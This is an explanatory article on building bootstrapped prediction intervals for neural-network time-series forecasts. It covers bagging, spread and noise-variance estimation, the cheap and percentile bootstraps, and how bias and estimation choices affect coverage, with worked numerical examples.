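# Bootstrapped prediction intervals for neural-network forecasts

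## Point forecasts, intervals and the bootstrap

A bootstrapped prediction interval is a range around a neural network's forecast that should contain the actual outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On its own, a forecasting network produces a point forecast, which is a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. To obtain a range, a forecaster trains many networks on randomly resampled versions of the same data, measures how much their outputs differ, and adds an estimate of the randomness in the outcome itself. The method assumes that disagreement between networks is a fair measure of how wrong their forecast is likely to be, which may not hold in a given case.

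### From a series to a trained network

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the number of bicycles rented in a city each hour. A network learns from pairs of inputs and correct answers, so the forecaster first has to cut the series into pairs. Petneházi (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, fed networks 16-hour stretches of rental data from Washington, D.C., and paired each stretch with the next hour's value, the target. A stretch and its target together form a sequence. The first sequence is hours 1 to 16 with hour 17 as the target, the second is hours 2 to 17 with hour 18 as the target, and so on. Two years of hourly data yield roughly 17,500 sequences, but neighbouring sequences share 15 of their 16 input hours.

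The network itself is a long chain of weighted sums and simple curved functions. Its weights are adjustable numbers. Training begins from random values, the starting weights, and changes them in small steps to reduce the average squared gap between outputs and targets:

$$\text{Err}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\hat y(x_i;w)\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the input part of sequence $i$, $y_i$ its target, $w$ the weights and $\hat y$ the network's output. Because the network is trained on squared error, its output estimates the mean of the outcomes that follow a given input. Suppose the same input occurs many times, followed half the time by 10 rentals and half the time by 20. An output of 10 or 20 gives an average squared error of 50, while an output of 15 gives 25, the minimum. In general, the average squared error of a fixed output $c$ equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared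 distance from $c$ to their mean, so the mean minimizes it. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, add that a network reaches this mean exactly only with unlimited data and unlimited flexibility; a real network approximates it.

### What goes into a forecast error

Write the outcome as its true mean for the given input plus noise that averages zero: $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the network's output from both sides, as Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, does, gives

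$$y-\hat y(x)=\big[f(x)-\hat y(x)\big]+\varepsilon$$

The bracket is the network's error about the mean. It has several causes, and because the noise in a new outcome is independent of anything the network learned from, the expected squared error is a plain sum:

$$E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{V_{\text{data}}(x)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{V_{\text{train}}(x)}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{\text{bias}^2(x)}_{\text{bias}}$$

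The noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is the part that no model using the same inputs can remove. Petneházi left out the available weather records, so any effect of rain on rentals that the recent hours did not already show counts as noise. More years of the same data would not reduce this noise. Richer inputs might, and Jain and Bates (2025) make this point about noise in general in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*.

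Sampling variation, $V_{\text{data}}$, arises because the training set is one of many that the same process could have produced, and each would have led to somewhat different weights. A straight-line fit has this source of variance too. Networks add training randomness, $V_{\text{train}}$, because the error has many local minima, and the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one the training reaches. Jain and Bates found that training randomness contributed more than sampling variation, though they tested classification and measured uncertainty by entropy instead of variance.

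In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) model the variance of the average of $M$ networks trained on the same data as $V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{train}}/M$. Under this model, averaging fifty networks nearly eliminates the variance from random starting weights but doesn't reduce the variance from the data sample, because all fifty share it.

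Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over every possible data set and training run. Heskes gives the example of a sharp peak in the data, which networks trained on few examples tend to smooth over. More flexible networks have less bias but more variance, so some bias usually remains. Any method based on disagreement between networks has trouble with bias, because networks that all flatten the same rush-hour peak will agree on a wrong forecast.

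### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range meant to contain the true mean $f(x)$. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome $y$, and since the outcome scatters around the mean, it has to be wider. The difference is easiest to see with no inputs at all, only a sample and its average. R Documentation's *Experiment with mouse* lists the survival times, in days after surgery, of seven treated mice: 94, 197, 16, 38, 99, 141 and 23. Their mean is 86.9 and their standard deviation $s$ is 66.8. The textbook 95% intervals are

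$$86.9\pm 2.45\,s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 86.9\pm 2.45\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{7}}$$

for the true mean and for an eighth mouse respectively. The factor 2.45 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample. The confidence interval runs from about 25 to 149 days, the prediction interval from about −88 to 262. (No mouse survives for −88 days. The formula assumes bell-shaped outcomes, and these are not.) With 100 mice and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to 13 days either side. The prediction interval would still extend 133 days either side, because the extra 1 under the root stands for the scatter of individual mice.

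A 95% confidence level means that if an experimenter repeated the whole study many times, with a new sample each time, 95% of the resulting confidence intervals would contain the true mean. For a network, repeating the study means collecting new data and training again, so a confidence interval has to account for both $V_{\text{data}}$ and $V_{\text{train}}$. A prediction interval also has to account for the noise variance. Heskes assumes that bias is negligible compared with the variance, and acknowledges that this generally makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

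### Coverage and width

To test prediction intervals, a forecaster sets aside outcomes that the networks have not seen and counts how many land inside. With lower and upper limits $L_i$ and $U_i$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[L_i\le y_i\le U_i\big],\qquad \text{mean width}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(U_i-L_i)$$

Coverage should match the nominal level, the share of outcomes that the intervals are meant to contain. Width matters too, because an interval from zero to a million rentals an hour always contains the outcome but is useless. The usual goal is therefore the right coverage at the smallest width. Estimating coverage also requires a fair number of outcomes, because with 100 independent ones, the measured coverage of a perfect 90% interval typically varies by about three percentage points by chance.

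Intervals can do well on both numbers and still be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) showed this with constant-width intervals on simulated data whose noise varied with the input. Coverage was 65%, close to the nominal 68%. Similarly, if 90% intervals for bicycle rentals contained 99% of night hours and 81% of an equal number of daytime hours, their overall coverage would be exactly 90%.

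Another of their objections concerns disagreement between networks. An overestimate of the noise can offset an underestimate of the network's own error, so good coverage of outcomes does not show that either estimate was right. Testing the confidence interval separately requires the true mean, which is available only in simulations, and it requires many simulated data sets. If the truth is a line through the origin and the analyst estimates its slope, the confidence interval either contains the line at every input or misses it at every input other than zero. Coverage within one data set is then 0% or 100%, even when the method is perfect.

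### The bootstrap

A confidence interval depends on how much an estimate would vary if the data were collected again. For an average, we can estimate this variation by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size, which gives 25.2 days for the mice. Most other estimates have no formula as simple. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a general substitute, the bootstrap, in *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979), and applied it to sample medians, regression parameters and the error rates of classifiers, among other problems. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new data sets from it. If the sample resembles the population, estimates from these new data sets should scatter around the original estimate roughly as estimates from repeated samples would scatter around the true value.

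To resample the seven mice from before, we draw one of their seven numbers at random, record it, put it back, and repeat until we have seven draws. This is called drawing with replacement. One resample might be 16, 94, 94, 141, 23, 197, 16, with a mean of 83.0. A second might be 38, 99, 99, 23, 141, 38, 94, with a mean of 76.0, and a third 197, 197, 141, 94, 16, 99, 38, with a mean of 111.7. The standard deviation of these three means is 18.9. As the number of resamples grows, it settles at 23.4. *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) gives a formula for computing this value exactly. It is $\sqrt{6/7}$ times the earlier figure of 25.2, and the difference disappears in large samples.

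The bootstrap is needlessly laborious for an average, but it is useful for more complicated statistics because the procedure stays the same. You resample the data, recompute the statistic each time, and take the standard deviation of the results. Efron and Gong used data from 15 American law schools, for which the correlation between entrants' admission test scores and their college grades was 0.776. They drew 1,000 resamples, and the standard deviation of the resulting correlations was 0.127. Fewer resamples are often enough. In a simulation with samples of 14, increasing the number of resamples from 128 to 512 reduced the typical error of the estimated standard deviation only from 0.067 to 0.064, and infinitely many would have given 0.063. For neural networks, where each resample requires a full training run, Heskes recommends 20 to 50.

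To bootstrap a neural network, the forecaster resamples whole sequences, keeping each sequence's inputs and target together. The forecaster then trains one network, called a member, on each resample, using new starting weights each time. The variance of the members' outputs for a given input, called the spread, reflects both sampling variation and training randomness. It does not measure bias, because the resampled estimates scatter around the original estimate even if that estimate is biased. Efron and Gong also assume independent observations, but time-series sequences that share 15 of their 16 steps are not independent.

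### Why a resample holds about 63.2% of the sequences

Drawing with replacement repeats some sequences and misses others. With $n$ sequences, a single draw misses a particular one with probability $1-1/n$, and all $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}\longrightarrow e^{-1}\approx 0.368$$

The limit follows from taking logarithms, since $n\ln(1-1/n)$ approaches −1 as $n$ grows. A particular sequence therefore appears at least once with a probability of about 0.632, so a resample contains on average about 63.2% of the distinct sequences. Convergence is quick, and the share is already 66.0% for seven mice. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) uses the 0.632 figure to correct error estimates.

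The roughly 37% of sequences that a member never trained on are useful as test cases for that member. Among 50 members, about 18 will have missed any given sequence. However, leaving sequences out means that each member learns from less variety than the full data set offers. Jain and Bates avoid this by giving every training case a continuous random weight instead of a whole-number count, so that no case drops out entirely.

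### Bagging

The members can also improve the forecast itself. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) proposed averaging the outputs of models fitted to different resamples, which he called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. Suppose two members forecast 90 and 110 and the outcome is 105. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125, while their mean forecast of 100 has a squared error of 25. The difference of 100 is the variance of the two forecasts. The same identity holds for any number of members, so averaging helps most when the members disagree most. In Breiman's tests on five data sets, bagging 25 regression trees cut the mean squared error by 21% to 46%. However, this identity measures the gain relative to the members, and a single model trained on all the data may be better than any of them. Breiman found that bagging can slightly harm stable methods, whose output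 hardly changes when the data change. He classed neural networks as unstable, so they stand to gain.

### From the bootstrap to recurrent networks

According to Dybowski and Roberts, two reviews in 1995 found no medical neural network that gave a measure of confidence in its predictions. Paass had already addressed the problem in 1992. In *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, he drew 30 resamples from 100 training cases, trained a small network on each from random starting weights, and used the distribution of outputs to judge how reliable each prediction was. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared the bootstrap with formula-based methods and found that the bootstrap performed best. Heskes, in a 1996 conference paper published in 1997, added an estimate of the noise variance from left-out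 cases, which extended the method from confidence intervals to prediction intervals. Petneházi applied a similar method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps, and resampled whole sequences instead of single observations. Caley and colleagues had bootstrapped a related type of recurrent network two years earlier, in work on robots that gather information.

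## How the forecast and its interval are computed

Heskes trains an ensemble of many networks to make the forecast, then one more network to estimate the noise. Petneházi keeps this order for time series but changes several steps.

### Training the members

The forecaster starts with $n$ training sequences $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and trains $M$ ensemble members, each on a resample of them. Member $m$ is a function $\hat y_m(x)$ that turns an input into a forecast. Petneházi trained on the first 70% of the rental series, roughly 12,000 sequences, and set $M=50$.

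Dybowski and Roberts call this pairs sampling, because each input stays with its own target. They also describe an alternative, residual sampling, in which the forecaster trains one network on the original data, keeps every input in place, and makes new targets by adding randomly drawn errors of that network to its outputs. Residual sampling assumes that the size of the errors doesn't depend on the input. This is probably false for hourly rentals, since a forecast can miss by far more in a busy hour than at four in the morning. Pairs sampling doesn't need this assumption, but it treats the inputs as random, and Heskes warns that it may give intervals that are too wide when an experimenter has fixed the inputs in advance.

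Heskes and Petneházi differ on when to stop training. A network that trains for too long starts to fit the noise in its training set, which is called overfitting. Heskes tracks each member's error on its left-out sequences and stops when that error begins to rise. Petneházi trains every member for 128 epochs, or passes through the resample. To limit overfitting, he uses dropout, which randomly disables half of the network's non-recurrent connections during training.

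The choice between early stopping and a fixed number of epochs also affects the noise estimate, because both authors reuse the left-out sequences to compute it. Early stopping uses the left-out errors to select the weights, so these errors are probably a little smaller than errors on entirely new data would be. With a fixed number of epochs, the left-out sequences don't influence training, but a member that begins to overfit at epoch 60 continues training until epoch 128.

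### Averaging the members

The bagged forecast is the plain average:

$$\bar y(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat y_m(x)$$

The two-member example in the previous section, with forecasts of 90 and 110, relied on an identity that is easy to prove. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks. Take one input with outcome $y$, and split each member's error into the error of the average and the member's distance from the average:

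$$(y-\hat y_m)^2=(y-\bar y)^2+2(y-\bar y)(\bar y-\hat y_m)+(\bar y-\hat y_m)^2$$

Now average both sides over the members. In the middle term, $y-\bar y$ is the same for every member, and the distances $\bar y-\hat y_m$ sum to zero, so the term vanishes. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-\hat y_m)^2=(y-\bar y)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat y_m-\bar y)^2$$

The last term is the spread with divisor $M$. It can't be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the mean squared error of the members. This holds for every outcome, even if the members are dependent or biased. Krogh and Vedelsby allow unequal positive weights that sum to one, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the algebra for that case line by line. The identity also applies beyond neural networks. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026)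 uses it for AI systems that forecast yes-or-no questions, where a system that disagrees with the others can improve the team's average.

The spread in this identity doesn't depend on the outcome, so a forecaster can compute it before the outcome is known. It is also a lower bound on the members' mean squared error, since $(y-\bar y)^2$ is never negative. It isn't an upper bound, because the members' forecasts can be close to each other but far from the outcome.

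The identity compares the average with the typical member, but other forecasts can be more accurate than the average. If the outcome in the two-member example had been 110, one member would have been exactly right and the average would have missed by 10. Networks trained on all the data may also do better. In simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues, the bootstrap average often had a root mean squared error about 20% higher than an average of networks all trained on the full data. Bagging is therefore less accurate, at least when the alternative is another ensemble.

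### The spread and the confidence interval

To estimate the variance of the forecast's error about the true mean, Heskes and Petneházi both use the variance of the members' outputs:

$$S^2(x)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat y_m(x)-\bar y(x)\big)^2$$

The divisor is $M-1$ because the outputs lie slightly closer to their own average than to the value that the average would approach with unlimited members. With 50 members, this raises the result by 2% compared with a divisor of $M$. The confidence interval is then

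$$\bar y(x)\pm t\,S(x)$$

where $t$ comes from a table of Student's t-distribution. The formula rests on two assumptions. One is that the forecast's error about the true mean follows a bell curve centred on zero. The other is the bootstrap principle, that resampling imitates the collection of fresh data.

The interval uses the variance of the members' forecasts without dividing it by $M$, because more resamples don't add any data. If 50 members have a variance of 4, dividing by $M$, as for the standard error of an average, would give 0.08. That figure measures only how much the average would move if the forecaster drew another 50 resamples from the same data. *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (2018) describes an intermediate version, which splits the members into groups and computes the variance of the group averages. If single members have a variance of 4,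 averages of five have a variance of about 0.8, so the interval becomes much narrower. A grouped estimate may well be too small, because averaging can't cancel the sampling error that all members share.

The factor $t$ widens the interval because $S^2$ is estimated from only $M$ numbers. For a 90% interval, $t$ is 1.645 if the variance is known exactly, 1.68 with 50 degrees of freedom, 1.73 with 20 and 2.02 with 5. Heskes sets the degrees of freedom to $M$, while Sluijterman and colleagues use $M-1$ in their later method. Standard theory gives $M-1$ when the deviations are from the members' own average, but the difference is negligible for 50 members.

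Using $M$ is right for a slightly different interval, the "cheap bootstrap". *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) gives its variance as

$$S_0^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat\psi_m-\hat\psi\big)^2$$

where $\hat\psi$ is the estimate from the full data and $\hat\psi_m$ the estimate from resample $m$. In large samples, the error of $\hat\psi$ and the deviations $\hat\psi_m-\hat\psi$ behave like independent draws from the same bell curve, and the ratio of the error to $S_0$ then follows a t-distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) proves that the resulting confidence interval has the right coverage in large samples for any number of resamples, even one. As *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) points out, the degrees of freedom here count computing effort instead of data.

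With only one resample, the factor for a 90% interval is 6.31, so the interval is valid but usually very wide. The theorem also assumes that the ordinary bootstrap works for the estimate, which is in doubt for neural networks. The interval is centred on a single network trained on the full data, so the forecaster loses the benefit of averaging several networks.

Heskes also gives a way to choose the factor without a t-table. The forecaster picks the smallest factor for which at most 10% of all $M\times n$ member outputs on the training inputs lie more than that many standard deviations from their average. This method does not assume that the members' outputs are normally distributed, but it still relies on the bootstrap principle.

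### Estimating the noise variance

The obvious estimate of the noise is the members' squared error on the training data. It is too small, because each member has partly fitted the noise in its own resample. Heskes uses the left-out sequences instead. Let $q_{im}=1$ if sequence $i$ is absent from resample $m$, and $q_{im}=0$ otherwise. The average over only those members that did not train on sequence $i$ is

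$$\bar y_{-i}=\frac{\sum_{m}q_{im}\,\hat y_m(x_i)}{\sum_{m}q_{im}}$$

Every sequence gets a nearly honest test error this way, and the forecaster doesn't need to set aside any training data.

The squared error $(y_i-\bar y_{-i})^2$ contains both noise and the forecast's own error about the mean. Since the spread is supposed to measure the latter, the next step subtracts it. In Petneházi's notation the subtraction has a floor at zero, and applied to the left-out average it reads

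$$r_i^2=\max\big\{(y_i-\bar y_{-i})^2-S^2(x_i),\;0\big\}$$

The floor prevents a negative variance estimate when a squared error is smaller than the spread, which happens often, but it also biases the estimate upward. If the spread at some input is 4, the forecast's error variance is also 4, and the noise variance is 9, the squared errors average 13, and subtracting 4 gives the correct 9. But if the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% of the squared errors are below 4. Raising the resulting negative differences to zero lifts the average to about 10.1, so the floor alone makes the noise estimate about 13% too high. *Tight Prediction Intervals* subtracts the spread without a floor, which avoids this bias but leaves negative targets in the data.

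A second network then learns how the noise variance depends on the input. Its output passes through an exponential, $\hat\sigma^2(x)=e^{g(x)}$, which keeps the variance positive whatever the value of $g$. Training minimizes

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\left(\ln\hat\sigma^2(x_i)+\frac{r_i^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x_i)}\right)$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the residuals under a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For a group of sequences with the same input, and so the same variance estimate $v$, the average loss without the factor of one half is $\ln v+\overline{r^2}/v$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average of the targets, which are the squared residuals. Its derivative, $1/v-\overline{r^2}/v^2$, is zero at $v=\overline{r^2}$, so the best estimate is the average squared residual. If that average is 9, the loss is 3.20 at $v=9$, 3.39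 at $v=18$ and 3.50 at $v=4.5$, so halving the best estimate raises the loss more than doubling it does.

When a target is exactly zero, the $\ln v$ term makes this loss fall without limit as $v$ shrinks, so a very flexible noise network could drive its variance towards zero around isolated sequences. A single squared error is also a poor estimate of the variance. If the true variance is 9, the square of a normally distributed error has a standard deviation of 12.7, and it takes about 200 sequences with similar inputs to bring the estimate within roughly 10%. Both problems are reasons to use a simple noise network.

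In his worked example, Heskes generated 50 data points from a known curve with noise that varied with the input, trained an ensemble of 25 networks, and fitted a very simple noise network with one hidden unit and only four adjustable numbers. The estimated noise variance was a step, quite far from the smooth true variance. The resulting intervals still contained 65% of 1,000 test points, against a nominal level of 68%. A simpler procedure that used training errors and ignored the spread among the networks reached only 58%. Heskes attributed the difference mainly to the use of errors on points left out of training. These results come from a single simulated data set, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the difference.

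Petneházi gave the noise network almost the same structure as the forecasting network, which had 32 recurrent units. His description of the errors also differs from Heskes's. The formula uses the error of the bagged forecast, which averages all members, while the noise network trains on the sequences left out "in the current bootstrap run". Taken literally, this means that about 63% of the members in the average have trained on the sequence. The errors and the noise estimate would then be too small, which would counteract the upward bias from the floor. Heskes averages only the members that did not train on the sequence, which removes the problem without extra training.

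### Adding the two variances

The last step is to add the spread and the noise variance:

$$s^2(x)=S^2(x)+\hat\sigma^2(x),\qquad \text{interval: }\ \bar y(x)\pm c\,s(x)$$

Take the spread of 4 and the noise variance of 9 again, with a nominal level of 90% and the normal factor $c=1.645$. The half-width is

$$1.645\times\sqrt{4+9}=5.93$$

If the bagged forecast is 100 rentals, the interval runs from about 94 to 106. An interval from the spread alone would have a half-width of $1.645\times 2=3.29$. If the forecast's error variance really is 4, outcomes differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of 3.61, and this interval contains only about 64% of them. An interval from the noise alone would have a half-width of 4.93 and contain about 83%.

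The papers differ in how they choose the factor $c$. Heskes takes it from the t-table or sets it from the data, by dividing each left-out error by $s(x_i)$ and choosing the value that at most 10% of the results exceed. Petneházi uses the t-distribution without giving the degrees of freedom. Dybowski and Roberts wrote that the right degrees of freedom for a network's prediction interval were unknown, and that Heskes's technique needed further analysis. *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) uses the factor from the normal distribution.

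With 50 members the choice hardly matters, since the t factor widens the example interval only from 5.93 to 6.04. With 5 members it gives 7.27. That much widening is hard to justify, because only the spread is estimated from 5 numbers, while the noise variance is estimated from all the training sequences. Sluijterman and colleagues use simulation so that the t-distribution widens only the part that depends on the number of members. They draw a value from the t-distribution, scale it by the standard deviation of the forecast's own error, add it to the forecast, and then add normally distributed noise with variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. After many repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the limits of a 90% interval.

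Contarino and colleagues also simplify the noise step by using one constant noise variance for every input. They compute each member's mean squared error on its own left-out data and average the errors over the members. This needs no second network, but it does not subtract the spread. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (2024), which proposes a faster way to run bootstrap simulations, uses the same interval in its neural-network test.

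The averaging identity gives the size of that omission's effect in the running example. The bagged forecast has an expected squared error of 13 and the spread among members is 4, so the expected squared error of a single member is $13+4=17$. The simplified method takes 17 as the noise variance and adds the spread again, for a total of 21. This increases the half-width from 5.93 to 7.54, and a nominal 90% interval then contains about 96% of outcomes. Contarino and colleagues note that intervals of this kind tend to be too wide, and this double counting is probably part of the reason.

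### The percentile variant

All the intervals so far are symmetric around the forecast. Rentals can't fall below zero but can rise a long way on an unusual day, so the outcomes may be skewed. Contarino and colleagues describe a second method, the percentile bootstrap, that doesn't assume a bell curve. Each member forecasts its left-out sequences, and the forecaster records the errors with their signs. The forecaster then picks one of these errors at random, $e_m$, and adds it to the member's output for the new input:

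$$\hat g_m(x)=\hat y_m(x)+e_m$$

If a member forecasts 98 rentals and the random error is +7, the adjusted value is 105. The forecaster does this for every member and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the adjusted values as the limits of a 90% interval. If large underestimates are more common than large overestimates, the interval extends further above the forecast than below it.

The method avoids the noise network and the table of factors, but it has two drawbacks. It draws the random errors from all inputs alike, so a quiet night hour gets the same errors as the rush hour. The double counting also remains, because a single member's left-out error already includes that member's deviation from the true mean. In the running example, the adjusted values again have a variance of about 21.

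### How many members, and the computing cost

Estimating the variance of the members' outputs reliably takes more members than estimating their average. Dybowski and Roberts give 25 to 200 resamples as the typical range for estimating a standard error, while Heskes gives 20 to 50. For normally distributed outputs, the estimated variance has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 32% with 20 members, 20% with 50 and 10% with 200.

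These errors have a small effect on the prediction interval's width because the noise variance also contributes to it. In the running example, 20 members would typically give a spread between 2.7 and 5.3, but the half-width would vary only between about 5.6 and 6.2. With 50 members, it would vary between about 5.7 and 6.1. A confidence interval doesn't include the noise variance, so it needs more members for the same relative precision.

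The noise step also requires a minimum number of members, because each sequence has to be absent from at least one resample. The chance that a sequence appears in all $M$ resamples is about $0.632^M$. With 5 members, about one sequence in ten would have no left-out forecast, compared with about one in 10,000 with 20 members.

Percentiles need many more members because they depend on the few most extreme values. With 50 members, only two or three adjusted values lie below the 5th percentile. Contarino and colleagues, following Efron and Tibshirani, call for more than 1,000 resamples. The running example supports a figure of that size, assuming that the noise variance is known and everything follows a bell curve. Each limit of the variance-based interval then typically moves by about 0.3 between sets of 50 members, while each percentile limit moves by roughly 1.4. The percentile method needs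 about 1,000 members to reduce that movement to 0.3. Adding several random errors to each member's output would help without further training, though the published algorithm adds only one.

Contarino and colleagues' experiments suggest that using more than 100 members changes variance-based intervals little. On a standard dataset of Boston house prices, the mean width of their 95% intervals was 16.2 with 100, 500 and 1,000 members, and coverage stayed at about 98%. A shortage of members therefore did not cause the excess coverage.

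Training takes most of the computing time, and training time grows in proportion to $M$. Petneházi trained 50 members for each of two types of recurrent network, plus the noise networks. He calls bootstrapping a "brute force method", but considers it feasible on modern graphics processors for series of manageable size. The members don't depend on one another, so a forecaster with enough machines can train them all at once. Every new forecast also requires running all $M$ members, which takes much less time than training them but may matter for a system that makes many forecasts a second.

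Sluijterman and colleagues designed their later method to reduce this computation. They train five networks on the full data and save a copy of each after 70% of the training. They then generate artificial targets from each finished network's forecasts and noise estimates, and repeat the last 30% of the training on those targets, starting from the saved copy. Because the copy starts from partly trained weights, it usually ends near the original solution, so the change in its output mainly reflects the change in the data. The mean squared change after retraining therefore estimates $V_{\text{data}}$, while the variance among the five original networks estimates $V_{\text{train}}$. Both estimates go into the earlier formula for the variance of the average, $V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{train}}/M$. The method takes as much computation as training 6.5 networks, instead of 20 to 50, although each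 new input must pass through ten networks, the five originals and their five retrained copies.

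## Does the spread across runs measure forecast error?

The spread measures how far the members lie from their own average, but a forecaster wants to know how far that average lies from the truth. Heskes connects the two as follows. If the forecast's error follows a bell curve centred on zero, the truth scatters around the forecast just as the forecast, over many repeated data sets, would scatter around the truth. Heskes then applies the bootstrap principle and substitutes the scatter of the members around the bagged forecast:

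$$\hat y_m(x)-\bar y(x)\quad\text{behaves like}\quad \bar y(x)-f(x)$$

For independent data, this inference is valid only if bias is negligible, errors are roughly bell-shaped, resamples differ from the original data as new data would, and training responds to a resample as it would to new data. Each of these conditions can fail. Even if they all hold, the two sides of the formula don't match, because the left side has a single network and the right side has an average of $M$ networks.

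### One member and the average of many

The variance of a single network's forecast consists of $V_{\text{data}}$, from the data sample, and $V_{\text{train}}$, from training randomness. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, call these two parts data variability and procedural variability. Every member has its own resample and its own starting weights, so if resampling works as intended, the spread contains both:

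$$S^2\approx V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{train}}$$

For a fixed data set, the members are independent draws, and averaging $M$ of them divides their variance by $M$. The effect of the data set itself remains, so over repeated data sets the variance of the bagged forecast is about

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)\approx V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{train}}}{M}$$

When all members train on the full data, the last term is $V_{\text{train}}/M$. Here it is larger because each member trains on its own random resample, which adds variance.

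In the running example, the spread is 4 and the noise variance is 9. Suppose the spread consists of $V_{\text{data}}=3$ and $V_{\text{train}}=1$. With 50 members, the bagged forecast has a variance of $3+4/50=3.08$, so its squared errors against outcomes average $3.08+9=12.08$. The prediction interval uses $4+9=13$, which makes it slightly too wide, and a nominal 90% interval contains about 91% of outcomes. The nominal 90% confidence interval leaves out the noise and uses 4 instead of 3.08, so it contains the true mean about 94% of the time.

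The discrepancy grows as training randomness makes up more of the spread. If $V_{\text{data}}=1$ and $V_{\text{train}}=3$, the spread is still 4, but the variance of the bagged forecast is only 1.08. The 90% prediction interval then contains about 94% of outcomes, and the 90% confidence interval contains the true mean more than 99% of the time. Training more members doesn't help, because the spread stays at 4. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that training randomness is probably the larger part on real data, so this case may be common. Huang and colleagues object that plain bagging mixes the two kinds of variation and does not directly provide confidence intervals.

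### How the noise step hides the error

The prediction-interval figures above assume that the forecaster knows the noise variance. In practice, the noise estimate is the squared left-out error minus the spread, and the interval then adds the spread back. Without the floor at zero, the spread cancels on average:

$$S^2+\big(\text{mean squared left-out error}-S^2\big)=\text{mean squared left-out error}$$

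With 50 members, a left-out forecast averages about 18 of them, so its variance in the first example is $3+4/18\approx3.2$ and its squared errors average 12.2. Subtracting 4 leaves 8.2, which underestimates the noise variance. Adding the 4 back gives 12.2, close to the required 12.08. The prediction interval therefore contains about 90% of outcomes, even though both variance estimates used to build it are wrong.

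Good coverage on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that the spread across runs measures forecast error, because errors on left-out data correct the spread there. The spread still determines how the interval's width varies from one input to another. It matters most for inputs unlike the training data, where there are no left-out errors to correct it.

The floor disturbs this cancellation. Let $T$ be the average squared left-out error at some input, let $u=S/\sqrt{T}$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the errors are bell-shaped, the average target for the noise network is

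$$E\big[\max\{e^2-S^2,0\}\big]=2(T-S^2)\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)+2T\,u\,\varphi(u)$$

With $S^2=4$ and $T=13$, this gives a noise estimate of about 10.1 instead of 9, the excess described in the previous section. The 90% interval then contains about 91.4% of outcomes. The floor inflates this estimate most when the networks disagree strongly and the data contain little noise. With a spread of 1 and a noise variance of 9, the estimate is 2% too high. With a spread of 9 and a noise variance of 4, it is 7.7, nearly double the true value, and coverage rises to about 94%.

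### Bias

Bias, by contrast, lowers coverage. Suppose all members share an error that makes the bagged forecast 2 too low on average at some input. The shared error doesn't change the spread, which stays at 4. If the noise estimate also stays at 9, coverage of the 90% prediction interval falls from 91% to about 86%. Coverage of the confidence interval falls further, from 94% to about 77%.

Heskes calls the assumption of unbiasedness a weak point of his method but defends it, partly by arguing that anyone who could compute the bias should first subtract it from the forecast. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't make the remaining bias small. He also argues that the noise step partly repairs the prediction interval, because bias enlarges the left-out errors too. The example supports this argument, since a bias of 2 adds 4 to the average squared error, raising it from 12.2 to 16.2, and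 coverage returns to about 90%.

The repair depends on whether the noise network assigns the extra error to the inputs where the bias occurs, and one as simple as Heskes's may not. If the bias affects one input in ten and the noise network spreads the extra error evenly over all inputs, coverage at the biased inputs is about 85%. The repair doesn't affect the confidence interval, because that interval doesn't use the noise estimate.

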